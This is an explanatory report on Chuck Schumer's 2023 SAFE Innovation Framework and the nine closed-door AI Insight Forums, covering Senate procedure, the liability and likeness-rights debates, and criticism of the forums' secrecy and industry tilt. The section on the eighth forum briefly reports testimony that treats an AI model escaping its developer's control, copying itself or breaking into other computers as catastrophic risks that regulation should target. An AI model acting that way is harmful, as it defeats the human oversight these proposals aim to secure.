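# Chuck Schumer's SAFE Innovation Framework and AI Insight Forums, and why no comprehensive AI law followed

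## What did Schumer propose in June 2023?

On June 21, 2023, Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat who was then majority leader of the US Senate, announced the SAFE Innovation Framework, a set of five principles for artificial intelligence (AI) law. SAFE stands for security, accountability, foundations and explainability. The fifth principle, innovation, was the overriding aim. Schumer also announced the AI Insight Forums, a series of meetings at which invited experts would advise senators. Nine forums took place behind closed doors that autumn, and a policy roadmap followed in May 2024. Congress has still not passed a comprehensive AI law.

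Interest in AI had surged since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that writes fluent text on request. On May 16, 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified under oath and asked Congress to regulate the technology. Weeks before Schumer's speech, scientists and executives, including some from Microsoft and Google, signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Other governments had already drafted rules. The law firm Mintz, in *Advancing the SAFE Innovation in the AI Age Framework* (2023), cited China's draft from April and the European Union's AI Act, a draft of which the European Parliament had approved a week before the speech.

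Jalonick (2023) noted in *Top Democrat Chuck Schumer calls A.I. a 'moment of revolution'* that Schumer's personal role in this legislation was unusual, since Senate leaders usually leave writing bills to committees and individual senators.

### How a bill gets through the Senate

When a senator introduces a bill, the Senate almost always refers it to a single committee, the one that handles the bill's main subject. The committee's chair decides which bills get attention. The committee may hold a hearing, where witnesses speak briefly and members take turns asking questions, but a bill can advance without one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025). The most important step is the markup, where members vote on amendments and then on whether to send the bill to the full Senate.

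After the committee stage, only the majority leader, by custom, proposes which bills the Senate takes up. This gives the leader power because floor time is limited, but the leader cannot force a vote. Opponents can filibuster a bill by prolonging debate or threatening to, and ending debate normally takes 60 of the 100 votes. They can usually filibuster even the motion to take the bill up. The Congressional Research Service's *The Legislative Process on the Senate Floor* (2019) concludes that cutting off debate therefore almost always requires some support from both parties.

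Schumer's side had 51 seats in 2023, so an AI bill needed at least nine Republicans to reach 60 votes in the Senate. It then had to pass the Republican-controlled House. Certain budget bills are exempt from the 60-vote rule, but rules for AI companies would not ordinarily qualify. The 60-vote rule still stands. *Chuck Schumer's Victory Preserves Democrats' Biggest Obstacle* (Mesa, 2026) reported in December 2026 that Democrats would be four votes short of 60 when they take back the majority, with Schumer again as their leader.

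### From the April outline to the summer briefings

Schumer's first announcement, in April 2023, was more specific about testing than his June speech. He proposed to make companies let independent experts test AI systems before each public release or update, and to give users the results. This requirement was meant to support four "guardrails", which the press release, Senate Democrats' *Schumer Launches Major Effort To Get Ahead Of Artificial Intelligence*, labeled Who, Where, How and Protect. Axios' *Scoop* (2023) explained that they covered who trained the algorithm and for what audience, where its data came from, how it arrives at its responses, and what ethical limits bind it. In June, Schumer left out the testing requirement and spoke only in general terms about regulating how companies develop, audit and deploy AI.

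In between, Schumer and his staff consulted widely, and he recruited three other senators. Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat and an engineer, had co-founded the Senate's AI caucus. Mike Rounds of South Dakota was the senior Republican on the Armed Services Committee's cybersecurity panel. Todd Young of Indiana had been the chief Republican negotiator on the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidized American semiconductor manufacturing. Schumer hoped to repeat that success, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Threat Unites Bipartisan Senate Group Helmed by Schumer*. But Young noted that lawmakers had worked on the semiconductor bill for years, whereas AI "hit most of us like a big bang".

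The four began by inviting all senators to three closed briefings, in a letter of June 6 (Schumer, Young and colleagues, 2023). There would be one on the present state of AI, one on its future and American leadership, and one on its use by the military, the intelligence agencies and foreign adversaries. Antonio Torralba, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave the first on June 13. The Washington Examiner's *'AI 101' briefing draws strong interest from senators* reported that senators who attended described it as "AI 101". Schumer later told the Senate that close to 70 senators had come (Congressional Record, 2023).

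The national security session, on July 11, was the first classified briefing on AI for the whole Senate. Speakers included Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, and Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary of defense. On July 26, officials from federal science and defense research agencies discussed where AI was heading. Two of the three briefings came after Schumer published his principles, while most senators were still learning the basics.

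### The five principles

Schumer gave the speech at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. He described a "two-part proposal" made up of a framework and a process. He began the framework with innovation, which he called "our north star".

He gave two reasons for putting it first. One was that the United States had led in the technologies that shaped the modern world, and AI could be its greatest achievement yet. The other was that if people did not believe companies were developing AI safely, their distrust would slow or even stop innovation. In the discussion afterwards, he said the danger was that the public would pull back and decide the whole thing was too dangerous (CSIS transcript, 2023). His plan therefore included safety rules largely because he thought innovation depended on them.

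That was a shrewd way to address Republicans and technology companies, but it gave no guidance for cases where the two aims conflict, such as a safety test that delays a product. Schumer mostly asked questions about innovation. He asked how much AI developers should cooperate and how much they should compete, and whether the government should spend money, grant tax relief, or leave the private sector alone. He also asked how to balance private and open systems, and how smaller firms could keep a chance against a few powerful ones.

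The other four principles each answered a particular fear.

- Security covered the country and its workers. Foreign adversaries or criminal groups could turn American advances to extortion or political upheaval. AI could also take jobs, first from low-paid workers and then from people with degrees in fields such as law, banking and software. Schumer's warning example was globalization, which he said had raised overall wealth at the cost of tens of millions of jobs while Congress was slow to help.
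- Accountability was about harm by businesses: tracking children, exploiting people with addictions or money troubles, and racial bias in hiring. Schumer put copyright here too, because he wanted musicians, writers and other creators to get credit and payment when someone uses their work. He said that the law should put some practices out of bounds, but did not list them.
- Foundations meant democracy, and elections above all. Schumer expected fabricated but believable footage of candidates as early as the 2024 campaign, and chatbots that could work on millions of individual voters. He also feared that the Chinese Communist Party would set the world's norms for AI if the United States did not.
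- Explainability meant that users should be able to ask why a system gave one answer and not another, and get a reply they can understand.

Schumer called explainability perhaps the most important principle, since the other three safeguards might fail without it. He said in *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework* that Congress needed to require companies to tell users, in simple terms, why a system gave an answer and where the answer came from. He ruled out forcing companies to reveal their algorithms, arguing that disclosure would harm innovation and help adversaries. Explainability was also the hardest principle to put into practice because, as Schumer conceded, "even the experts don't always know why these algorithms produce the answers they do."

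A company can in principle explain a decision without publishing its algorithm. A bank, for example, can tell an applicant that it refused a loan because of low income and still keep its scoring formula secret. The concession about experts raises a harder problem. If a developer does not know why its system gave an answer, a law can require an explanation, but the company may have only a plausible story to offer. Somebody would have to examine the system to check that story, and even full access might not settle whether it is true. The independent testers in the April plan could have done some of that work in confidence, but the June speech included no such role.

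Schumer knew that explainability was an unsolved problem. A week earlier, in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Vital All-Senators Briefing*, he had called it a "cutting-edge technological research question". At CSIS he asked experts and companies to find a fair solution that Congress could then use. The content of the rule would therefore depend on unfinished research, done largely by the companies it would regulate.

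### The case against relying on hearings

The second part of Schumer's proposal was a new process for developing AI policy. At a congressional hearing, he said, witnesses read opening statements and then each member asks questions for five minutes, often on different issues. He argued that this format wouldn't produce good policy because AI was changing too fast and Congress had too little experience of it. He warned that "by the time we act, AI will have evolved into something new." He wanted developers, scientists, workers, advocates and national security specialists, including skeptics, around one table, "doing years of work in a matter of months".

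Schumer listed ten topics. The first was asking the right questions. The others were innovation; the workforce; copyright and other intellectual property; national security; what he called "doomsday scenarios"; use cases and risk management; privacy and liability; AI's role in social life; and transparency, explainability and alignment (making AI systems act as people intend). In the discussion, he said that he had mentioned nine forums and that there might be others.

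Schumer's complaint about the hearing format was fair. Five-minute turns give witnesses little chance to answer one another and senators little chance to follow a technical argument fully. His claim about speed is less convincing, because hearings were never the main obstacle. A committee can skip hearings more easily than it can skip the markup, and forums would not create floor time or supply the 60 votes needed in the Senate. At best, they could help indirectly, if senators from both parties attended and left in closer agreement.

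A stronger argument for meeting outside the committees is that AI does not fit neatly within any single committee's jurisdiction, as the four senators in the Senate AI Working Group wrote in their roadmap a year later. Ordinary committee work continued in the meantime. The day before the third briefing, the Judiciary Committee questioned Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, at a hearing on AI regulation.

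### What "comprehensive" meant

Schumer told the CSIS audience that he and his colleagues would "work very hard to come up with comprehensive legislation", but he did not present a bill. His speech did not give a legal definition of AI, name a regulator or set penalties. His July letter to colleagues, *Schumer Dear Colleague On Upcoming Work Period* (2023), called the framework "an outline". More definite proposals already existed. According to Nextgov's *Schumer says 'don't count Congress out' when it comes to regulating AI* (2023), Senators Michael Bennet and Peter Welch had introduced a bill for a new federal commission to oversee digital platforms and AI providers.

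"Comprehensive legislation" can mean one large statute that sets rules for AI across many uses, or a package of bills that several committees draft and the leadership coordinates so that together they cover the field. A single statute would normally go to one committee, and a dispute over any part could hold up the rest. With separate bills, the Senate can pass what it agrees on and leave the rest for later.

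Some people close to the effort did talk of one statute. A source told Axios that the four senators discussed "a comprehensive AI bill" when they first met in May (*Bipartisan Senate group looks to tackle AI legislation*, 2023). Rounds suggested something like the National Defense Authorization Act, the wide-ranging defense bill that Congress passes every year. A bill of that kind can carry many separate measures, which blurs the distinction between one law and several. Don Beyer, a Democratic member of the House, doubted there would be a single bill: "Big comprehensive bills, they're really hard to pass." Mintz nonetheless read the June speech as a plan for an "omnibus legislative package".

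Schumer's own words better fit a package of committee bills. He said committees must remain the "key drivers" of Congress's response, and he had already asked their chairs to look for common ground with their Republican counterparts. He named five chairs, whose committees dealt with commerce, homeland security, Senate rules and elections, intelligence, and the judiciary. In the prepared text, the chairs would help "us" develop proposals. In the speech as delivered, he said the chairs would develop them "once they hear from our forums", which more clearly leaves the drafting to them. Just before the first forum, Heinrich similarly suggested finding the points on which both parties agreed and putting them "together in a package".

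Schumer said that success was "not guaranteed" and that it might be too difficult for legislation to deal with every issue, but that even a few solutions would be worth pursuing. This was consistent with his change of course in May 2024, when he said he would back individual bills as they gained support, according to Axios' *Bipartisan Senate group releases sweeping AI report* (2024). In June 2023, though, he still had a quicker and larger result in mind. Asked at CSIS how long the legislation would take, he declined to set a deadline but said that "months would be the proper timeline".

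## How did the nine forums work, and what was said in them?

At each forum, 15 to 22 invited speakers met with the working group, the four senators who ran the series. Other senators and their staff could listen, but the organizers kept out the press and the public. The first forum, on September 13, 2023, lasted most of a day. Jalonick and O'Brien (2023) reported in *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others* that each speaker had three minutes on a topic of their choice, and then Schumer and Rounds led a group discussion. The senators in the audience could not ask questions.

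Later forums were shorter. The second ran for three hours, and several others for two. The hosts often split a session in half. At the sixth, Schumer and Young led an hour on privacy, then Heinrich and Rounds led an hour on liability, according to *Senator Schumer Opening Statement Sixth AI Insight Forum* (2023).

Speakers could answer one another more freely than witnesses at a hearing can, as Schumer had promised in June, but they did not get much more time. With 16 speakers in two hours, an equal share was seven and a half minutes. Dominique Harrison, who spoke at the fourth forum about discrimination in lending, said there wasn't enough time to raise her hand again. Several attendees said that Hoan Ton-That, chief executive of the facial recognition company Clearview AI, got a notable amount of speaking time, partly because the format was so loose.

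### The public record

These accounts come from Gabby Miller's *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (2023), published on the news site Tech Policy Press. Miller listed the speakers at the forums and interviewed some of them afterwards. Most of the people she quoted at length came from universities, think tanks, unions and advocacy groups, and she recorded less of what AI executives said.

The other main source is the speakers' written statements. The organizers asked for up to five pages in advance, according to *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (Bourgon, 2023). Schumer's office posted statements on his Senate website, though not from every speaker. The U.S. Senate's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* lists 15 of that day's 17 speakers, and its *Statements From The Ninth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial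 Intelligence* lists all 21 speakers.

These documents are prepared texts and may differ from what people said in the room, although Schumer's office described them as "the statements made at the forum". The text from Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, chief negotiator of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, still shows an editor's deletions and a reminder to check whether a House bill had come out yet.

| Forum | Date (2023) | Subject | Speakers |
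|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | September 13 | Opening forum | 22 |
| 2 | October 24 | Innovation | 21 |
| 3 | November 1 | Workforce | 15 |
| 4 | November 1 | High-impact uses, such as finance and health | 16 |
| 5 | November 8 | Elections and democracy | 18 |
| 6 | November 8 | Privacy and liability | 16 |
| 7 | November 29 | Transparency, explainability, intellectual property and copyright | 19 |
| 8 | December 6 | Extreme risks and alignment | 17 |
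| 9 | December 6 | National security | 21 |

The speaker numbers match the lists and running totals that Miller published. They add up to 165, but only 163 people spoke, because two appeared twice. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, spoke at the first and ninth forums, and Amanda Ballantyne, who directs the technology institute of the union federation AFL-CIO, spoke at the second and eighth.

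### The show of hands

At the first forum, Schumer asked the speakers whether government should have a role in overseeing AI. By his account, "every single person raised their hands". The group included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman as well as civil rights and labor leaders.

They disagreed about what the role should be. Some wanted a new agency, while others preferred to work through existing bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops technical standards. Some companies favored requiring AI developers to obtain licenses, but IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, opposed that. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had already proposed an authority that could audit certain AI systems before licensing them. Schumer said after the meeting that whether to create an agency was "one of the biggest questions we have to answer".

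Schumer's question was too broad to settle any of this. A speaker could raise a hand in support of research grants, voluntary standards, or mandatory licenses for releasing powerful models. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told reporters that government had a part to play "both on the innovation side and building the right safeguards", but an AI company can welcome help with innovation and still resist most safeguards.

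The day after the second forum, Schumer told the Senate that "everybody" there had again agreed that government must be involved (*Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks*). The attendees made it clearer how little this agreement ruled out, since they included both the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and the physicist Max Tegmark. A week before the forum, Andreessen had published a manifesto that, as Miller described it, appeared to equate AI regulation with murder. Tegmark had helped write an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems.

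The show of hands still had some use. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist and former White House adviser, said it had set a baseline, so that the discussion could move from whether to regulate to what to regulate and how. It also made opposing all regulation later more awkward for the companies in the room. But the speakers had no votes in the Senate, and a Republican senator could agree that government had a role while still voting against nearly every bill that gave it one. Young said he had joined the effort to make sure that Congress acted, but not "more boldly or over-broadly than the circumstances require".

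Speakers came closer to agreement on money. Schumer told the Senate that there was "universal agreement" at the second forum that Congress must invest heavily in AI. His prepared remarks, *Majority Leader Schumer Closing Remarks At The Senate’s Second AI Insight Forum*, said only that "almost all" of the experts had called for sustained federal investment. The figure they discussed, at least $32 billion a year for nondefense work, was far more definite than anything they had agreed about rules. A national commission on AI and security had recommended that amount in 2021.

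### Who should pay when AI causes harm

The sixth forum dealt in detail with liability rules. When an AI product injures someone, several firms may share responsibility. *Statement of Samir Jain* (Jain, 2023) described a chain in which one firm compiles the training data, another uses it to train a model, a third builds a chatbot or other application on the model, and a fourth offers that application to customers. Jain, of the digital rights group Center for Democracy & Technology, suggested that liability should depend partly on who was best placed to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. He told Miller that most speakers agreed.

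But they applied the principle to different firms. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, wanted the law to focus on operators, the firms that put AI systems to use. In *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum on "Privacy and Liability"*, Castro (2023) argued that customer service bots and medical tools may run on the same model, whose developer cannot foresee every risk in every use. He wanted regulators to consider whether an operator had taken reasonable steps to limit foreseeable risks.

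Mackenzie Arnold, of the Legal Priorities Project, put more of the burden on developers. In *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Arnold (2023) pointed out that smaller firms at the end of the supply chain may be sued first, though they often have less power to prevent harm. Large developers may also use contracts to pass the cost to them. Arnold recommended strict liability, which applies even to careful firms, for the gravest harms. These included attacks on critical infrastructure, harm from biological or nuclear weapons, and damage by a model that escapes its developer's control. For AI harms generally, Arnold recommended letting a victim collect full damages from any responsible firm and leaving the firms to divide the bill among themselves.

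Much of this disagreement came from the different harms each had in mind. Castro was thinking mainly of ordinary failures in a particular use, while Arnold's strictest proposals were for disasters. A law could hold operators responsible for ordinary failures and developers responsible for disasters, but cases in between are harder. If a hospital's chatbot invents a drug dose, the hospital chose to use it for medical advice, but the model's developer may be better able to stop it from inventing facts.

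Others at the forum disagreed about how much new law was needed. In *Written Statement of Gary Shapiro*, Shapiro (2023) argued on behalf of the Consumer Technology Association, a trade group, that courts could handle AI under existing product liability law. He asked Congress to protect AI innovators from "frivolous and unfounded lawsuits". Chris Lewis, president of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, also wanted to use existing law where it was sufficient. He thought developers and deployers should generally be liable, because users can rarely see how a system works, and he wanted a specialist regulator for digital platforms.

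The speakers also argued over Section 230, a law from the 1990s that protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. If a chatbot makes a false and damaging claim about someone, the company might argue that the claim came from other people's material in the training data. Arnold thought the most sensible reading was that generative AI creates its own content, and asked Congress to state that Section 230 does not cover it. Lewis also thought the law gave no protection. Castro acknowledged that many legal observers held this view, but he wanted Congress to extend the protection to text that a system generates automatically from other people's information. He compared such text to the snippets a search engine shows under its results.

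That comparison works best when a chatbot summarizes a source accurately. It's much weaker when the chatbot makes a claim found in none of its sources, which is when an injured person most needs someone to sue. The American Action Forum's *Section 230 in the Era of Generative AI* describes the law on this point as still ambiguous.

### Rights in a voice and a face

The actors' union and the film studios both attended the seventh forum, weeks after reaching a tentative deal to end a four-month strike. The deal required studios to get performers' informed consent before using digital replicas of them, and to pay for the use, but it covered only film, television and streaming. Crabtree-Ireland, of the actors' union, wanted a federal intellectual property right in voice and likeness that would protect everyone. He had a recent example from the union's vote on the deal, when someone circulated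 a fake video of him saying things about the contract that he did not believe.

In October, senators from both parties had released a draft bill, the NO FAKES Act, that would create such a right. The union supported it. The studios' trade body, the Motion Picture Association (2023), shared the performers' concern about replicas that could replace them and agreed that a targeted law might be appropriate, but it was not ready to endorse the draft.

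The studios objected on free speech grounds. A law against digital replicas restricts what filmmakers can show, so a court would probably apply its most demanding test, which requires the government to prove that the law serves a compelling interest and is no broader than necessary. The Motion Picture Association thought protecting performers' livelihoods might meet the first requirement. To meet the second, it wanted exemptions for news, parody, documentaries and films about real people, among other uses. One of its examples was *Forrest Gump*, which placed real presidents in invented scenes. It also wanted the federal law to override state laws where they applied to replicas in films and other expressive works.

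So the union and the studios mostly disagreed about exceptions, a disagreement that careful drafting can reduce. They were further apart on copyright. The union wanted AI companies to get permission and pay before training on copyrighted works. The studios, which own many of those works, said that courts should decide case by case whether such training was lawful and that Congress should not change copyright law yet.

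Negotiations over the use of people's likenesses continued after the forum. In June 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously advanced the NO FAKES Act, and the studios urged Congress to pass it, according to the Motion Picture Association's *MPA Statement on Senate Judiciary Committee Advancing the NO FAKES Act* (2026). The studios were already discussing the bill's text with Senate staff before the forum met, though the forum may have helped.

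The same session produced a concrete proposal on explainability, the principle Schumer had called perhaps the most important. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, designs models whose reasoning people can follow. She told Miller that for high-stakes decisions, the law should ban "black box" models, whose workings people cannot understand, whenever an equally accurate understandable model can be built. Then nobody would have to trust a company's explanation of a system that the company itself does not understand. The rule could work well for scores that help judges decide on bail, for example. It would have less effect on chatbots, since nobody had built an understandable model that could match them.

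### Seventeen answers about catastrophe

Schumer opened the eighth forum, on December 6, by asking the 17 speakers for their "p(doom)" and "p(hope)", their estimates of how likely artificial general intelligence (AGI) was to turn out disastrously or well. AGI is AI that can match or exceed people at most mental tasks. Each speaker had 30 seconds or less to answer.

Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the safety of smarter-than-human AI, gave a figure in the double digits. He told Miller that he did not find an exact number very useful. He thought the chance was "unacceptably high" whether it was that of a coin flip (50 percent), two heads in a row (25 percent) or Russian roulette (about 17 percent). His written statement said that human extinction is the most likely outcome if developers build smarter-than-human AI before anyone has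 learned to align it. The two answers are compatible because the spoken figure also allows for the chance that people solve the problem first or hold off building such systems.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, rejected the question. The threat was "not a probability, it's a decision problem", he said, because people were choosing what would happen, not forecasting the weather. This is a fair objection to treating the number as fixed. But legislators also have to decide how much burden a precaution justifies, which requires at least a rough idea of the risk.

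Several speakers put the risk at zero. Russell said they were almost exactly the people with a financial interest in the matter, such as employees of AI companies and investors in them. His impression is hard to check because he did not name them and the published accounts do not give everyone's answer.

Hodan Omaar, a skeptic and policy analyst at ITIF, declined to put a number on the risk and said her estimate was in the same range as for other hypothetical, unproven risks. In *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, Omaar (2023) compared fears of "God-like AI" with the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. The comparison shows that alarming predictions about new technology can attract experts and still be wrong. It is less helpful for judging AI, because several companies were trying to build AGI,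 while the physicists were not trying to build a dangerous black hole. Omaar still proposed an institute to develop tests for AGI, watch for its arrival and prepare a response.

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and AI investor, was more dismissive, referring in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023) to "vastly overhyped fears of catastrophe". Okezue Bell, president of the technology advocacy group Fidutam, questioned whether AGI should be the main concern. He thought present problems such as discrimination and disinformation could grow into much larger dangers if governments left them alone.

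These views led to very different policy proposals. Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, wanted developers to prove to regulators that their systems were safe before releasing them, as makers of aircraft and medicines must. Since nobody could yet define "safe" precisely, he suggested starting with a few "red lines". A developer would have to show that its system would not copy itself, break into other computers, reveal classified information or defame real people. Bourgon wanted a federal office that could license the most advanced AI development, a registry of advanced chips, and an international agreement not to build smarter-than-human AI until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe. Omaar's institute would have let companies choose whether to take part.

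Schumer ended the session by listing points he thought "we can all agree on". In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement Eighth AI Insight Forum* (2023), these included enforceable guardrails and more research on alignment to reduce existential risk. The first was that AI is "the ultimate dual-use technology", meaning people can use it for good or harm. He had used the same phrase in his opening remarks, *Senator Schumer Opening Statement Eighth AI Insight Forum* (2023), before anyone else had spoken. His list is therefore better evidence of what he hoped to build on than of what the 17 speakers had come to agree on. The list did not cover whether developers should need the government's permission to release a model, the main question Russell and Bourgon had asked Congress to decide.

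## Were the forums too secret and too close to industry?

Critics said that the forums were too secret and that technology companies dominated them. These are separate charges. The charge of secrecy is largely right. The charge of industry dominance is fair for the first forum and, in a different way, for the ninth, but not for the whole series.

### The case against closed doors

The objections began before the forums. In June 2023 the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research group that assesses governments' AI policies, and Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group, wrote to Schumer about his closed briefings for senators. They supported his aim of bipartisan legislation but told him that "the work of the Congress should be conducted in the open", according to VentureBeat's *Senate meeting with top AI leaders will be closed-door*. The groups argued that senators should record and publish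 anything they had learned about risks from AI.

The letter also asked Schumer to release the briefing materials, open later meetings to the public, and consider people harmed by badly designed AI systems. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), who helped write the letter, recalled in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that even the commission on the September 11 attacks had recognized the need for public hearings. This is a good argument for discussing AI openly, at least on subjects such as hiring or copyright. It doesn't apply to the July briefing, which was classified.

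Senators made similar complaints about the first forum. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat on Schumer's own leadership team, said that "tech billionaires" who wanted to lobby for rules protecting their near-monopolies could do it in public. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, refused to attend. The Washington Times (2023) reported that he called the event "a giant cocktail party" for Big Tech.

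Warren objected to the format as well as the closed doors. She told the Washington Examiner (*Schumer AI forum draws ire of Big Tech foes in the Senate*, 2023) that senators at a hearing can ask tough questions, sometimes of witnesses under oath. At the first forum they could only submit questions in writing. John Thune, then the second-ranking Senate Republican, also complained that senators had no chance to be heard, which televising the forum would not have changed.

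Rounds said the doors were closed to avoid "grandstanding" and to make senators comfortable asking about a subject they might not know well, according to NBC News Clone's *Senators voice skepticism about Schumer's AI summit*, a reposted news report. The worry about grandstanding was reasonable, but the second reason made little sense because most senators could not ask anything aloud at the meeting.

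Venkatasubramanian, who later spoke at the second forum, told VentureBeat that people can be more direct in private because they don't have to keep to public talking points, but that nobody can then hold them accountable for what they say. Some senators found the first session useful. Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, had expected "a nothingburger" but said she learned a lot.

The written statements that Schumer's office published gave the public a fair idea of what many speakers wanted, but they don't show how speakers responded to one another. At the eighth forum, for example, participants discussed whether companies such as OpenAI might be promoting fears about AI to win rules that would keep competitors out. Attendees told Miller that the group quickly rejected this theory. Without a transcript, outsiders can't tell who rejected it or whether they had good reasons.

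Schumer told reporters after the first forum that later ones could be open to the public, Axios reported. None was.

### The public hearing a day earlier

The forums did not replace public hearings. Axios (2023) counted four hearings on AI in the week of the first forum. One of them, held on September 12 by a Judiciary subcommittee on technology, was an example of a more open process. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Hawley was its senior Republican.

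Three witnesses testified under oath: Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft; William Dally, the chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia; and Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University. The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2025), includes their testimony and their written answers to later questions. Hawley asked Smith to raise the minimum age for using Bing's chatbot, and Smith would not commit to it. Smith went to Schumer's forum the next day, but anything he was asked there stayed private.

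The witnesses also had a specific proposal to discuss, which Blumenthal and Hawley had published on September 8. Blumenthal called it the first "tough, comprehensive legislative blueprint" for AI protections, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). Companies developing high-risk AI would have to get a license from a new independent body, test their systems for harm before deployment, and report failures afterwards. The plan would also make companies liable for harms such as privacy breaches and civil rights violations. WIRED reported in *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023) that the license requirement would cover face recognition and language models like GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model.

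Smith endorsed an independent agency and licenses for advanced models and high-risk uses. Dally accepted that some high-risk uses might need licenses, but dismissed uncontrollable AGI as "science fiction". Anyone could later compare these positions with what the companies did.

The hearing was more open than the first forum, but its witnesses were less varied. Two of the three came from industry, and none from a union or civil rights group. The record lists only seven senators as present. Some of the work on the plan was also private. Blumenthal had met Smith before the hearing, and he defended talking to anyone who could help him learn about AI.

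Schumer could have kept the round-table format and still made the discussions public. If he feared that cameras would encourage speeches, he could have kept them out and published a transcript afterwards. Speakers might have been more guarded, but the public would have had a record of what they told senators.

### Counting the speakers

Miller estimated that about 60 percent of the speakers at the first forum came from high-profile technology companies. The list of 22 names that VentureBeat published gives a range, depending on whom one counts:

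- Ten were current company leaders, or 45 percent.
- With Bill Gates of Microsoft and Eric Schmidt of Google, both former chief executives, the number rises to 12, or 55 percent.
- With the heads of the film studios' and aerospace companies' trade associations, it rises to 14, or 64 percent.

The other eight were three union leaders, two civil rights leaders, and three researchers or critics of the industry. Hawley dismissed the non-industry guests as a way to improve the event's image. Schumer called the group "balanced and diverse" in a speech quoted in Axios' *Tech CEOs descend on Washington for AI forum* (2023). It was diverse, but industry clearly had the largest share, partly by design. Rounds said the point of the forum was for senators to learn all they could from business, according to Communications Daily's *Schumer’s AI Forum Divides Republicans* (2023).

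Industry's share of the speakers fell after the first forum. By Miller's count, 44 of the 108 speakers at the first six forums (41 percent) were from industry, nearly 40 were from civil society and 14 were from academia. If about 13 of those 44 spoke at the first forum, a little over a third of the speakers at the next five were from industry. The workforce forum had five union leaders and four company representatives among its 15 speakers. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University who spoke at the fourth forum, said she had been unhappy with the balance of the first but was glad that later ones included more diverse voices.

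"Civil society" was a broad category, though, and its speakers were not necessarily critics of industry. It included unions and civil rights groups, but also think tanks that often agreed with companies. Castro, who wanted Section 230 to protect some chatbot output, came from the think tank ITIF.

The ninth forum, on national security, shows the same problem. Miller called it perhaps the least balanced of the nine. Eleven of its 21 speakers (52 percent) came from businesses, counting Schmidt, an investment firm and consultancies. That share was slightly smaller than the first forum's on a similar count, but the rest of the group was different. Two speakers represented civil liberties groups, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Brennan Center for Justice, and one a union. Most of the others were retired officers, former officials or specialists in defense and security, who were less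 likely to challenge the companies' case for more military AI.

Some organizations also had speakers at several forums, which a count of individuals doesn't show. Microsoft had speakers at the first, third, fifth and ninth forums, and ITIF at the third, sixth and eighth. Google appeared three times, but so did the union federation AFL-CIO. Miller counted only two repeat speakers, Schmidt and Ballantyne, but the published lists show two more. Alex Karp of the data company Palantir and Eric Fanning of the Aerospace Industries Association both spoke at the first and ninth forums, so the 165 places went to 161 people, not 163.

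### Clearview and the missing artists

Critics objected to some of the guests, most sharply to Hoan Ton-That of Clearview AI, who spoke at the fourth forum. They said his company had violated people's privacy by training face recognition on their pictures without consent. Evan Greer, of the advocacy group Fight for the Future, said that asking Clearview how to regulate AI was "like inviting an arsonist to a meeting about fire safety". Schumer did not answer questions about the invitation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Schumer insight forums address workforce and high-risk industries*.

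Senators had reason to hear from Clearview. Face recognition was one of the uses Blumenthal and Hawley wanted to license, and senators needed to understand how police and armies used it. Ton-That reportedly described how Ukraine identified Russian soldiers with Clearview's software and how investigators tracked child predators. A labor leader replied that others had used face recognition to watch workers and unmask protesters. But senators could have heard all this at a public hearing, where they could also have questioned Ton-That under oath about how the company got its pictures.

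Artists complained that they were left out. Before the first forum, more than 70 artists who use generative AI wrote to Schumer asking to be heard. Creative Commons, a nonprofit that promotes the sharing of creative work, organized the letter and noted that the guest list included the film studios' association and the Writers Guild but no artists who worked with the technology. After the second forum, the writer and director Justine Bateman pointed out that the guild's president, Meredith Stiehm, was the only artist among the 43 witnesses so far.

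The letter came from people who used AI in their work, while Bateman worried about the threat it posed to Hollywood and the visual arts. Schumer partly met the complaint in November, when the seventh forum included the musician Rick Beato, the actors' union and a film crews' union, but far fewer senators were attending by then.

### Who got heard

More than 65 senators, about two-thirds of the chamber, attended the first forum. Jason Oxman, a technology lobbyist who spoke at the fourth, estimated that about ten attended it besides the four hosts, on a busy voting day in the Senate. Besides the hosts, Miller listed 11 senators across the two forums on November 8, as well as two at the eighth forum and five at the ninth.

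The first forum was therefore probably the only one that most senators attended, and it had the most famous executives. Industry thus had a larger role in what senators heard in person than its 41 percent share of speakers over the first six forums suggests. But staff, who do much of the work of drafting bills, also came. Miller described the room at the eighth forum as more crowded than usual with guests and congressional staff, though few senators were there.

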